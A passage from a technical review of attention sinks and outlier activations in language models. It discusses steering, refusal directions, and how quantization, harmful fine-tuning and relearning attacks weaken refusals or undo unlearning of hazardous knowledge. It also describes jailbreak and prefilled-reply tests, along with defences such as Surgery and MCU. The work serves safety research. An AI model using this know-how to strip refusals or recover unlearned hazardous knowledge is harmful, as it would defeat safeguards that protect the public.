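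$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,\frac{\lambda\,W_V r}{\mathrm{rms}(h_j)} = \lambda\,W_V r\,\sum_j\frac{a_{ij}}{\mathrm{rms}(h_j)}$$

where $h_j$ is the steered activation. If all tokens have the same length, the last sum is the same however the head distributes its attention, because the weights add up to one. The average of many copies of a vector is that vector.

Spike tokens are the exception. In the example above, a head that attends to ordinary tokens receives a steering component of 28.6. A head that gives 95.7% of its attention to the sink receives only $0.957\times1.45 + 0.043\times28.6 \approx 2.6$. Heads that are idle because they attend mostly to the sink therefore stay mostly idle under steering. Slightly more than half of that 2.6 comes from the sink, even though the sink's own steering component is only 1.45.

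The two studies can both be right because they steer at different places, and because Cheng and colleagues explain how steering changes refusal, while Luo and colleagues explain why it damages other abilities. A vector added to the queries can act only through attention scores, whereas one added to the residual stream also reaches the values and the feed-forward blocks. Steering through the residual stream may shift attention in ways that barely affect refusal but do affect maths. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, one such method lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 75.2% to 14.0%. Freezing the attention scores during residual-stream steering and then testing maths would show how much of that loss comes from changes in attention.

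The behaviours also differ. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, and they warn that some of their findings may not apply to other concepts.

### Outlier channels in averages and similarity measures

Steering vectors come from averages, and researchers compare them by cosine similarity. A few very large channels can distort both.

When activations are averaged over all tokens of a prompt, a spike of 1,000 in one channel at the first token adds 100 to that channel's average in a 10-token prompt and 50 in a 20-token prompt. If the examples of a behaviour have 10 tokens and the examples without it have 20, the steering vector gets a value of 50 in that channel only because of the difference in length. With two such channels, the error has a norm of 71, which is larger than that of an ordinary activation. Many studies avoid this problem by taking the activation at a single late token.

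A shared outlier channel can also inflate the cosine similarity between otherwise unrelated vectors. If two vectors have 4,096 channels, with one outlier channel at 60 in both and the others set to 1 or −1 at random, their cosine is about $3600/(3600+4095) \approx 0.47$. Shi and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2021 which found that a few dominant directions can degrade representations in this way. Subtracting each channel's mean before comparing vectors removes the constant part.

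That remedy can backfire when the aim is to protect the model. A channel that always holds 60 has zero variance, so a method based on covariance would treat it as free to change. Its second moment, the average of its square, is 3,600, which marks it as the most important channel in the vector. The second moment therefore gives a better warning when the model depends on a constant.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, use the second moment for this purpose, although they motivate it by correlated features and not by outlier channels. Their method, COAST, keeps the length of the activation and changes only its direction. With $h$, the target direction $d$ and the new activation $x$ all scaled to length 1, it solves

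$$\min_x\; (x-h)^\top\Sigma\,(x-h)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x\rVert = 1,\;\; d\cdot x = \alpha$$

where $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[hh^\top]$ over a sample of text. The constraint fixes how far the activation must turn towards $d$, and the objective makes changes expensive in directions where activations are usually large. If all directions cost the same, the solution is Slerp, a plain rotation of $h$ towards $d$.

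$\Sigma$ protects spike channels much more strongly when it is computed from raw activations than when every activation is first scaled to length 1. With one spike token in every 100, the raw version penalizes changes to a channel that spikes to 1,000 about 10,000 times as heavily as changes to an ordinary channel. With scaling, the ratio is only about 20.

Nguyen and colleagues found that this measure of damage closely predicts lost accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with correlations below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But they got these figures by varying the steering strength, and stronger steering both increases nearly any measure of change and lowers accuracy. A plain distance might therefore correlate almost as well.

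The comparison with Slerp is a better test of the weighting, and it shows small, mixed results. In Llama-3.2-3B, COAST raised the success rate of steering from 52.7% to 54.8% and average accuracy from 60.1% to 60.4%. In Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate fell from 7.6% to 6.9% and accuracy stayed at 71.4%. Each benchmark had only 100 questions. COAST outperformed simply adding a vector by up to 20 points of accuracy at the same success rate, but most of that advantage seems to come from preserving the activation's length.

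Rotation can add far more of the steering direction to spike tokens than addition does. If every token must reach a cosine of 0.45 with $d$, the spike token in the example gets a steering component of 28.6 after RMSNorm, compared with 1.4 under addition. This follows from the required cosine, whatever $\Sigma$ is. The spike channels shrink only from 45.2 to 40.5, so the token could remain a sink. But its value vector, normally close to zero, would now contain the steering direction, and every head that attends to the sink would copy that direction to other tokens. Leaving spike tokens out of the rotation would avoid this.

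### Extreme coordinates in refusal directions

The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests also has a few unusually large entries. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) examined this direction in four models. Most coordinates followed a roughly Gaussian distribution around zero, but between one (in Phi4-Mini) and eight (in Qwen3-4B) were extreme, meaning they lay more than 2.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the values. The signs of these extreme entries differed from model to model.

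Eight extreme coordinates are far more than chance would produce. A single extreme coordinate is weaker evidence, because about one in seven Gaussian vectors with 3,000 entries would have at least one.

It is not known whether these coordinates are spike channels, but there are two reasons to doubt it. Siu and colleagues measured the direction at the last token of the prompt, where massive activations do not normally occur. The direction is also a difference between two averages, so any value that is the same for harmful and harmless requests cancels out.

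Outlier features are a more likely explanation for the extreme coordinates of the refusal direction, because they are large at many tokens. If a channel usually holds 60 and harmful requests raise it by 5%, the difference is 3, while the same relative change in a channel that holds 1 is 0.05. An extreme coordinate may therefore reflect the channel's scale more than its relevance to refusal. Dividing each coordinate by its channel's standard deviation would help separate the two. Comparing the extreme coordinates with a list of the model's spike channels would show whether they match.

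Siu and colleagues also describe the direction as sparse, because 51% to 54% of its channels account for 95% of its squared length. But the largest 55% of the entries in a random Gaussian vector account for the same share. They found that a randomly rotated version of the direction no longer steered the models, and concluded that the original channels are special. However, a randomly rotated direction no longer points towards refusal, so it would probably have failed whether or not the original channels are special. The direction's few extreme coordinates are better evidence that refusal is partly aligned with single channels.

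### Changing the sink to improve a model

The steering methods so far either spare the sink or disturb it by accident. A few groups have changed it on purpose.

Shi and colleagues developed WeMask to reduce the spike token's influence on attention. It sets some of the token's channels to zero before the attention blocks that follow the layer where the spike forms, choosing the channels with the largest learned scales in the preceding RMSNorm. The table shows Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on five knowledge and reasoning tests. The first column of scores is for a model fine-tuned normally and masked afterwards, and the second is for one fine-tuned with the mask in place.

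| Channels masked | Masked after fine-tuning | Masked during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – |
| 10% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| 30% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| 50% | 64.7% | 64.8% |
| 70% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| 100% | 37.9% | 62.2% |

The gains are at most half a point and do not appear in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, masking without further training slightly lowered all five scores.

The last row is more informative because it shows that fine-tuning can remove most of a model's dependence on the spike token. Erasing the token's input to attention ruined the finished model's performance, but a model fine-tuned with that input erased lost only about two points.

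Accuracy depends heavily on which channels are masked. On PIQA, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy was 80.3% without a mask and 81.0% with WeMask. It fell to 49.2% when Shi and colleagues masked the channels with the largest activations, and to 56.0% when they masked random channels. Since WeMask can remove 70% of the channels without harm, the spike channels are probably among the 30% it keeps, which have the smallest learned scales. WeMask would then mostly remove channels that the spike has already shrunk, which would explain why its effects are so small.

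Adding a gate to a finished model worked less well than training with one from the start. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with gated attention, it averaged 69.8% on a slightly different set of five tests, compared with 73.2% after normal fine-tuning. They suggest that the gate disrupts what the model has already learned.

*BOS Summary* keeps the sink and puts information into it. The first token normally cannot attend to the tokens after it. This method allows it to do so at one chosen layer while the model processes the prompt, so it can gather a summary of the whole prompt, including any image. Later tokens can then use this summary whenever they attend to the sink. The table gives average accuracy on four tests with images. All methods except the first use the same step-by-step prompting. ZeroTuning rescales the attention that the first token receives, and SinkTrack adds features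 of the prompt to the sink from outside.

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step prompting | ZeroTuning | SinkTrack | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.0% | 72.6% | 74.0% | 73.9% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.3% | 77.3% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 78.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.6% | 67.0% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.3% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 71.2% | 73.9% |

BOS Summary scored 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than step-by-step prompting in all four models. The other two methods helped only Qwen2.5-VL-7B and lowered the average in the other three models. The standard deviations of these averages are mostly between 0.7 and 1.6 points, so the gains are modest but consistent. An earlier method, OutRo, also let sink tokens attend to later ones, and its developers found that this step alone helped only marginally on questions about video and sound.

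One attention layer can affect a spike token despite the token's large activations. If the layer comes after the spike has formed, the new information barely changes the direction of the token's vector. But the sink's value vector is often close to zero, so even a small addition could make up much of it, and many heads give the sink most of their attention. If the layer comes before the spike, the added information could weaken the spike itself. In either case, the sink would differ from text to text. *BOS Summary* reports that the sink then receives less attention and the prompt's words and image patches receive more.

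## Safety training, unlearning and refusal in edited models

People often edit a chat model further after safety fine-tuning or unlearning, for instance by rounding its weights to 4 bits so that it can run on a laptop. Such an edit might disturb an attention sink or massive activation that refusal depends on. Safety training might also work by changing one of these training artifacts.

Evidence linking an artifact to refusal or forgetting is direct if an experiment changed the artifact and then measured the behaviour. It is correlational if the artifact and the behaviour only varied together, and inferred if the link is deduced from how the parts work. Most studies of safety in compressed models measure behaviour but not artifacts, so any link to artifacts has to be inferred.

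### Quality scores and refusals after quantization

Engineers who check that a quantized model has kept its quality often assume that it has kept its safety too. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and number format. The six models had up to about 7 billion parameters. The formats were seven levels of GGUF, which many people use to run models on their own computers, and two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which use sample texts to choose the rounded weights.

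Kadadekar paired measures of quality with measures of safety, such as refusal of harmful requests and truthfulness. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. In nine of the 51 combinations, quality changed by less than two points while refusals fell by at least ten. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The table shows some of them, with quality measured by BERTScore, which compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer.

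| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, about 2 bits | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Labelling errors probably don't explain the drops. One language model labelled the answers, and a second relabelled 11,470 items and agreed on 89.9%. All nine cases remained under the second model's labels. But a quality gain of eight points is more than rounding should produce. Something else may also have changed, such as the software or the prompt format, so rounding may not be the only cause of the largest drops.

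Kadadekar also examined the internals of 17 of the versions. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original direction in every quantized version, including those that had stopped refusing. Neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this difference was no larger in the dangerous versions.

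That ratio is the study's closest link to outliers, but it may reflect the neurons' scale more than their role in safety. Choosing neurons by the absolute difference in their activations favours neurons with large activations. If these neurons also have large weights, they have wide rounding steps and therefore large rounding errors.

### Rounding error compared with random noise

Refusals might be so fragile that any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding would weaken them. Kaya tested this in November 2026 (*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*) on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In one test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. In the other, the model wrote the whole reply to each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around refusals.

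Rounding to 4 bits shifted two of the models in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of the prepared replies, up from 18.0%. Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 points (confidence interval 6.0 to 33.4). Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Each model shifted in only one of the tests, and a third model, Qwen3-4B, did not shift significantly in either.

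Kaya then made control models from the rounding error $E = Q(W) - W$, where $W$ is a weight matrix and $Q(W)$ its rounded version:

- Three controls shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights.
- Three replaced the errors with Gaussian noise of the same overall size in each row.
- One subtracted $E$ instead of adding it, which reverses every error.
- Two added half of $E$ and twice $E$.

The table shows how the share of harmful or compliant replies changed, in percentage points.

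| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, prepared replies | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Six random controls, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The random controls show that the direction of the effect in these models depends on the particular errors, not only on their size. The effect grew almost in proportion to the size of the errors. Half the error made Llama-3.2-3B 5.8 points less compliant but raised perplexity by only about 0.5%, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the change.

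The controls do not show which errors matter, because $E$ covers the whole model. In Llama, the three shuffled versions changed compliance by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, and the three Gaussian versions by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8. Shuffling keeps the largest errors in the groups with the widest steps, which contain unusually large weights, while the Gaussian noise was added without regard to groups. Part of the effect could therefore depend on where the outlier weights are, but three versions of each kind are too few to rule out chance. Rounding only the groups with the largest weights, and then only the others, would test this directly.

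The two studies got opposite results for Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's GPTQ version refused 20.9 points less often, while Kaya's complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often. The studies used different prompts and different quantized models. Kaya's results suggest that the choice of quantized model matters, because each version has its own rounding errors. Both studies found little effect from Q4_K_M, a 4-bit GGUF format. It changed refusal rates by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's models and had no significant effect on either of the two models Kaya tested with it.

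### Recognizing danger and refusing

A model may recognize that a request is dangerous and still answer it. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) measures this recognition just before the first token of the reply. In each layer, the researchers listed the 100 tokens that the model's internal state made most available for later use and counted those related to risk, illegality or refusal. Their score is the probability that a harmful prompt produces more such tokens than a harmless prompt with alarming words, where 0.5 is chance.

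Four of the six models had recognition scores of about 0.97 or higher at 16 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed no score by more than about 0.01. At 4 bits, the score of Qwen3-1.7B fell from 0.895 to 0.854, but its share of harmful answers did not rise (20.4% before and 18.8% after). This evidence is correlational.

One of the six was a Qwen3-4B model from which someone had already removed the refusal direction. Rounding it to 4 bits raised its recognition score from 0.593 to about 0.68 and lowered its share of harmful answers from 90.4% to 87.5%. Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that rounding partly undid the edit that had disabled refusals. The effect on behaviour was small, and the rounded model still refused none of the harmful prompts.

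### How rounding can undo unlearning

Rounding can also erase edits meant to make a model safer. Unlearning usually changes each weight very little, because larger changes would damage the model's other abilities. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that unlearning benchmarks use peak learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while large models are typically trained at rates at least ten times higher.

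In their version of rounding with a shared scale, the step is the largest weight in a group divided by 8 for 4 bits, or by 128 for 8 bits. Suppose the largest weight is 0.8 and unlearning raises another weight from 0.23 to 0.24. With 4 bits, the step is 0.1 and both values round to 0.2, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 0.00625 and the change remains, because the old value rounds to 37 steps and the new one to 38.

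*QUAIL* (2026) describes changes smaller than half a step as the ones at risk. Half a step is not a sharp limit, because a weight close to a boundary can cross it after a tiny change. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of size $\delta$ alters the rounded value with probability

$$P = \frac{\delta}{\Delta}\qquad\text{for } \delta \le \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the step. In the example, one weight in ten would change. A change of half a step alters the rounded value half the time, and only a full step always does.

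Zhang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on models trained on news articles or the Harry Potter books. With methods that protect other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose before 4-bit rounding and 83% after it. The table shows one method on the Harry Potter books. The first score measures how closely the model reproduces the text, and the second measures how well it answers questions about related material it should keep.

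| Model | Reproduction of the books | Retained material |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 66.9 |
| Original, 4 bits | 85.3 | 50.5 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 33.7 |
| Unlearned, 8 bits | 12.4 | 35.1 |
| Unlearned, 4 bits | 75.6 | 51.3 |

After rounding to 4 bits, the unlearned model resembles the rounded original on both scores. Rounding reversed both the intended forgetting and the accidental damage to retained material, which is direct evidence that quantization can undo unlearning. AWQ and GPTQ gave similar results to plain rounding on the news data.

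The step size alone does not explain the recovery. If unlearning raises 1,000 weights by 0.01 each, the total change is 10. With a rounding step of 0.1, about 100 of them move to the next grid point, so the total change is still about 10. Rounding replaces a smooth update with a noisy one that has the same average. Whether the forgetting survives depends on how many weights move and how sensitive the model is to the noise.

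Recovery also varies between studies. *DurableUn* (2026) found it at 4 bits but not at 8, while *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at either precision for its own unlearning method. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) used the same benchmark as Zhang and colleagues but saw no clear recovery, even with ordinary fine-tuning. With the method shown in the table, their model's reproduction score on the books stayed at 0 after 4-bit rounding, and its knowledge score fell from 34.6 to 23.6. They had tuned the balance between forgetting and retaining, which may have led to larger weight changes. The 83% figure therefore does not apply to unlearning in general.

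### Whether outliers widen the step

Because the largest weight in a group sets the step, an outlier weight makes small changes to its neighbours more likely to disappear. The largest weight in OLMo-1B, for example, is 0.83, which would make the 4-bit step in its group about 0.10. Every other weight in the group below 0.05 would then round to zero before and after unlearning. This affects only 63 other weights in a group of 64, but it could affect thousands or millions if a whole row or matrix shares one scale.

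Plain weight rounding does not use activations, so massive activations and outlier features cannot widen its quantization step. They could matter indirectly in AWQ, which rescales weights according to the activations they multiply.

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues vary the number of bits and the rounding method, but not the size of the largest weight, so the claim that outliers cause forgotten knowledge to return is inferred from the formula. A direct test would store the largest weight of each group separately, as some quantization methods do with outliers, and check whether less of the forgotten knowledge returns.

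### Making unlearning survive rounding

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, uses a higher learning rate but updates only the modules with the largest gradients on the material to be forgotten. With the method in the table, SURE lowered the 4-bit reproduction score from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score on retained material also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. With another unlearning method, it cut accuracy on a truthfulness test from 35.1% to 0.2% even before rounding.

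A higher learning rate may add risk if the selected modules contain super weights, since overly large steps may have ruined the selectively retrained OLMo models. It is unknown whether this contributes to SURE's side effects.

Abitante and colleagues instead trained low-rank updates at a higher learning rate and merged them into the weights before rounding. With one unlearning method on the books data, this raised the 4-bit score on retained material from 50.2 to 58.1 and lowered the reproduction score from 41.2 to 20.3. But with the same method on the news data, the reproduction score rose from 23.9 to 37.8, meaning the model forgot less. The models they fine-tuned in the ordinary way had recovered little knowledge to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether low-rank updates prevent recovery.

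*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates the changes in selected layers and measures the share of edited weights that move by at least half a quantization step. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weights at which unlearning survives small disturbances. It reports less recovery of forgotten material under 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ, with similar or better performance on retained material. Unlike counting the weights that move, this approach addresses the noise that rounding adds.

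### Sink attention during harmful fine-tuning

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models. If the customer's data contains harmful examples, the model can lose its refusals. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, developed a defence that uses attention sinks. (They are a different group from the Liu and colleagues who studied repeated fact editing.)

For each head $h$, they measure the average share of attention $\alpha_h$ that other tokens give to the sink. They do this once on harmful answers to harmful prompts and once on refusals, and call the difference sink divergence:

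$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusal})$$

About half the heads have a positive value at first. During fine-tuning, Surgery adds a penalty on positive values to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{h}\max(0, d_h)$$

where $n$ is the number of heads and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. If a head gives the sink 62% of its attention on harmful answers and 58% on refusals, it adds 0.04 to the sum. A head with 40% and 45% adds nothing. The penalty therefore teaches heads not to use the sink more during harmful answers than during refusals. After training, more than 96% of heads had a negative sink divergence.

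In the main test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 90% of them maths problems and 10% harmful. The table shows the share of harmful answers to three sets of harmful requests.

| Test | No defence | Best earlier defence | Surgery | Gain over the best earlier defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 27.60% | 14.80% | 8.90% | 5.90 points |
| HarmBench | 28.75% | 20.75% | 9.50% | 11.25 points |
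| SorryBench | 30.91% | 22.50% | 12.95% | 9.55 points |

Maths accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 64.7% without a defence. The harmful training examples came from BeaverTails, so the results on the other two sets are better evidence that the defence generalizes.

The benefit was smaller in Gemma2-9B, which gave 8.2% harmful answers with Surgery and 9.5% with the best earlier defence. Its maths accuracy was lower with Surgery, at 77.1% compared with 80.4%. When the learning rate was ten times higher, Llama gave 23.3% harmful answers with Surgery and 19.3% with one of the earlier defences.

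### Whether sinks cause harmful learning

Surgery gives direct evidence that constraining attention to the sink during fine-tuning can reduce harmful answers, but this does not establish that sinks cause a model to learn harmful behaviour. Liu and colleagues give two further reasons to think they do.

The first is correlational. As the share of harmful training data rose from none to half under one of the earlier defences, the number of heads with positive sink divergence rose from 553 to 580. Llama3-8B has 1,024 heads, so the increase is less than 3% of the total.

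The second is a test of switching off heads after fine-tuning, but the paper describes its outcome inconsistently. The introduction, the figure caption and the argument for the hypothesis say that switching off heads with positive divergence makes the model less harmful, but the sentence describing the plotted result says the opposite. The first version fits the paper's conclusion, so that sentence may be a mistake, but the test is not firm evidence until someone repeats it.

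Findings about sinks in other models do not resolve the question either. A head usually adds little when it attends to a sink, so a head with positive divergence should be less active during harmful answers than during refusals. Switching it off would then remove more from refusals, which could make the model more harmful.

Liu and colleagues also tested a penalty based on the size of each head's activation instead of its sink attention, again penalizing heads with higher values on harmful answers than on refusals. With this penalty at its best setting for each model, 9.4% of Llama's answers were harmful, compared with 8.9% with Surgery. For Gemma, the figures were 11.6% and 8.2%. Both models had higher maths accuracy with the activation penalty than with Surgery.

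The two measures classified 508 heads differently, about as many as two unrelated measures would. Penalties that single out such different heads work almost equally well in Llama, so the benefit may come from making the model process harmful answers differently from refusals, whatever feature the penalty uses. The gap between the penalties is larger in Gemma, so sinks may still play a specific role.

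Sink divergence may also reflect the style of the answers. A sink's share of attention depends on how many other tokens can receive attention, and refusals are often short. The formula does not correct for length.

Two experiments would separate cause from correlation. One would reverse the penalty, so that heads use the sink more on harmful answers, and check whether the model becomes more harmful. The other would apply the same penalty to attention on an ordinary token. If that worked as well as Surgery, the effect would not be specific to the sink.

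### Pruning and the location of safety behaviour

There is less evidence about pruning. In a review of earlier work, Liu and colleagues describe a study in which switching off neurons important for safety in the first ten layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat almost disabled its refusals.

Llama 2 7B creates its massive activations in the second layer, so some of those neurons could be the hidden units that create them. This is only an inference from their location. Comparing the list of neurons with the two known units, 7890 and 10411, would show whether they overlap.

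The most important layers also differ between models and methods. According to the same review, one method ranked the early layers as most important in Llama 2 7B, the middle and final layers in Gemma2-9B, and the last layer in Qwen2-7B. A rule about which layers to protect in one model may therefore fail in another.

### Which directions unlearning should change

Further training can undo unlearning even without any rounding. In a relearning attack, someone trains the model on part of the forgotten material, and knowledge of the rest returns. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, traced this to the directions that unlearning changes. (This is not the group that introduced attention sinks.)

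They analysed feed-forward activations in Llama-3.1-8B and found that a few dominant directions account for most of the variation. Gradient-based unlearning mainly changes these directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change. Under simplifying assumptions, they derived the share recovered along direction $k$ after $T$ training steps:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T)$$

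where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If an attack recovers 5% of the change along a minor direction, it recovers over 99% along one with 100 times the variance.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the direction of the average activation and the most dominant of the other directions before computing the unlearning loss, so training mostly changes the remaining directions. To test whether the choice of directions matters, Xiao and colleagues also removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions. The table shows accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions after a relearning attack, where lower is better and guessing gives 25%. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 64.0% on the biology questions.

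| Directions removed from the loss | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| Dominant (MCU) | 31.6% | 26.4% |
| Middle-ranked | 36.9% | 29.3% |
| Random | 37.6% | 29.7% |

General knowledge barely changed, with MMLU scores between 64.5% and 65.2% in all these runs. The runs also all used an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients. Without that technique, MCU helped much less, lowering accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after the attack from 55.8% to 52.0%.

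The dominant directions may include those of spikes or outlier features, because a single spike token can dominate the variation in the residual stream, and the average direction contains every channel that is large at most tokens. If so, MCU might also protect features that the model depends on. This is an inference, because the experiments compare directions by their variance and don't test whether they contain spikes.

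The same arithmetic suggests a risk for RMU, another of the tested methods, which moves each token's vector towards a fixed random vector and uses the squared distance between them as its loss. If the target is short, a spike token with a vector of length 1,416 would contribute almost 500 times as much to the loss as an ordinary token with a vector of length 64. Including the first token would therefore mostly train the model to shrink that token's spike. If the first token is BOS, the change would also affect harmless texts. Leaving spike tokens out of the loss would avoid this.

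Liu and colleagues also cite work showing that someone who deliberately tampers with a model can exploit sink positions to weaken unlearning.

### Restoring refusals after compression

Extra precision does not reliably restore a quantized model's original behaviour. In Qwen2.5-3B, the standard 4-bit version produced 6.2 points more harmful continuations than the original. Kaya also tested two versions that use more memory, and found an increase over the original of 4.1 points with smaller groups of weights and 8.0 points with some layers at 6 bits. AWQ removed the shift in Llama-3.2-3B but not in Qwen2.5-3B. None of the 8-bit versions shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests, so 8 bits is the safer choice where memory allows.

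Restoring selected layers to full precision may help. Prosvirnin and colleagues report that restoring a few layers of a 4-bit model noticeably changed its behaviour. They chose the layers by their relation to the refusal direction, not by how well each layer distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. They report this only as a side observation, and it does not show that the method would repair edited models in general.

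To reduce testing, Kadadekar developed a measure for deciding which quantized versions need full safety tests. It tracks how much the wording and length of refusals have changed, since models that refuse less often also begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. The measure flagged all nine dangerous versions and one borderline case, while counting different openings alone caught nine of those ten. It rated 23 of the 45 versions as low risk. Kadadekar set the measure's weights and threshold on these same versions, so it would need recalibrating for other models or software.

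Tests of a repaired model should compare rates over many prompts. In Kaya's study, 8-bit rounding changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of the prepared replies, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rate hardly moved. A repair that restores refusals on a few chosen prompts may likewise have little effect on the overall rate.
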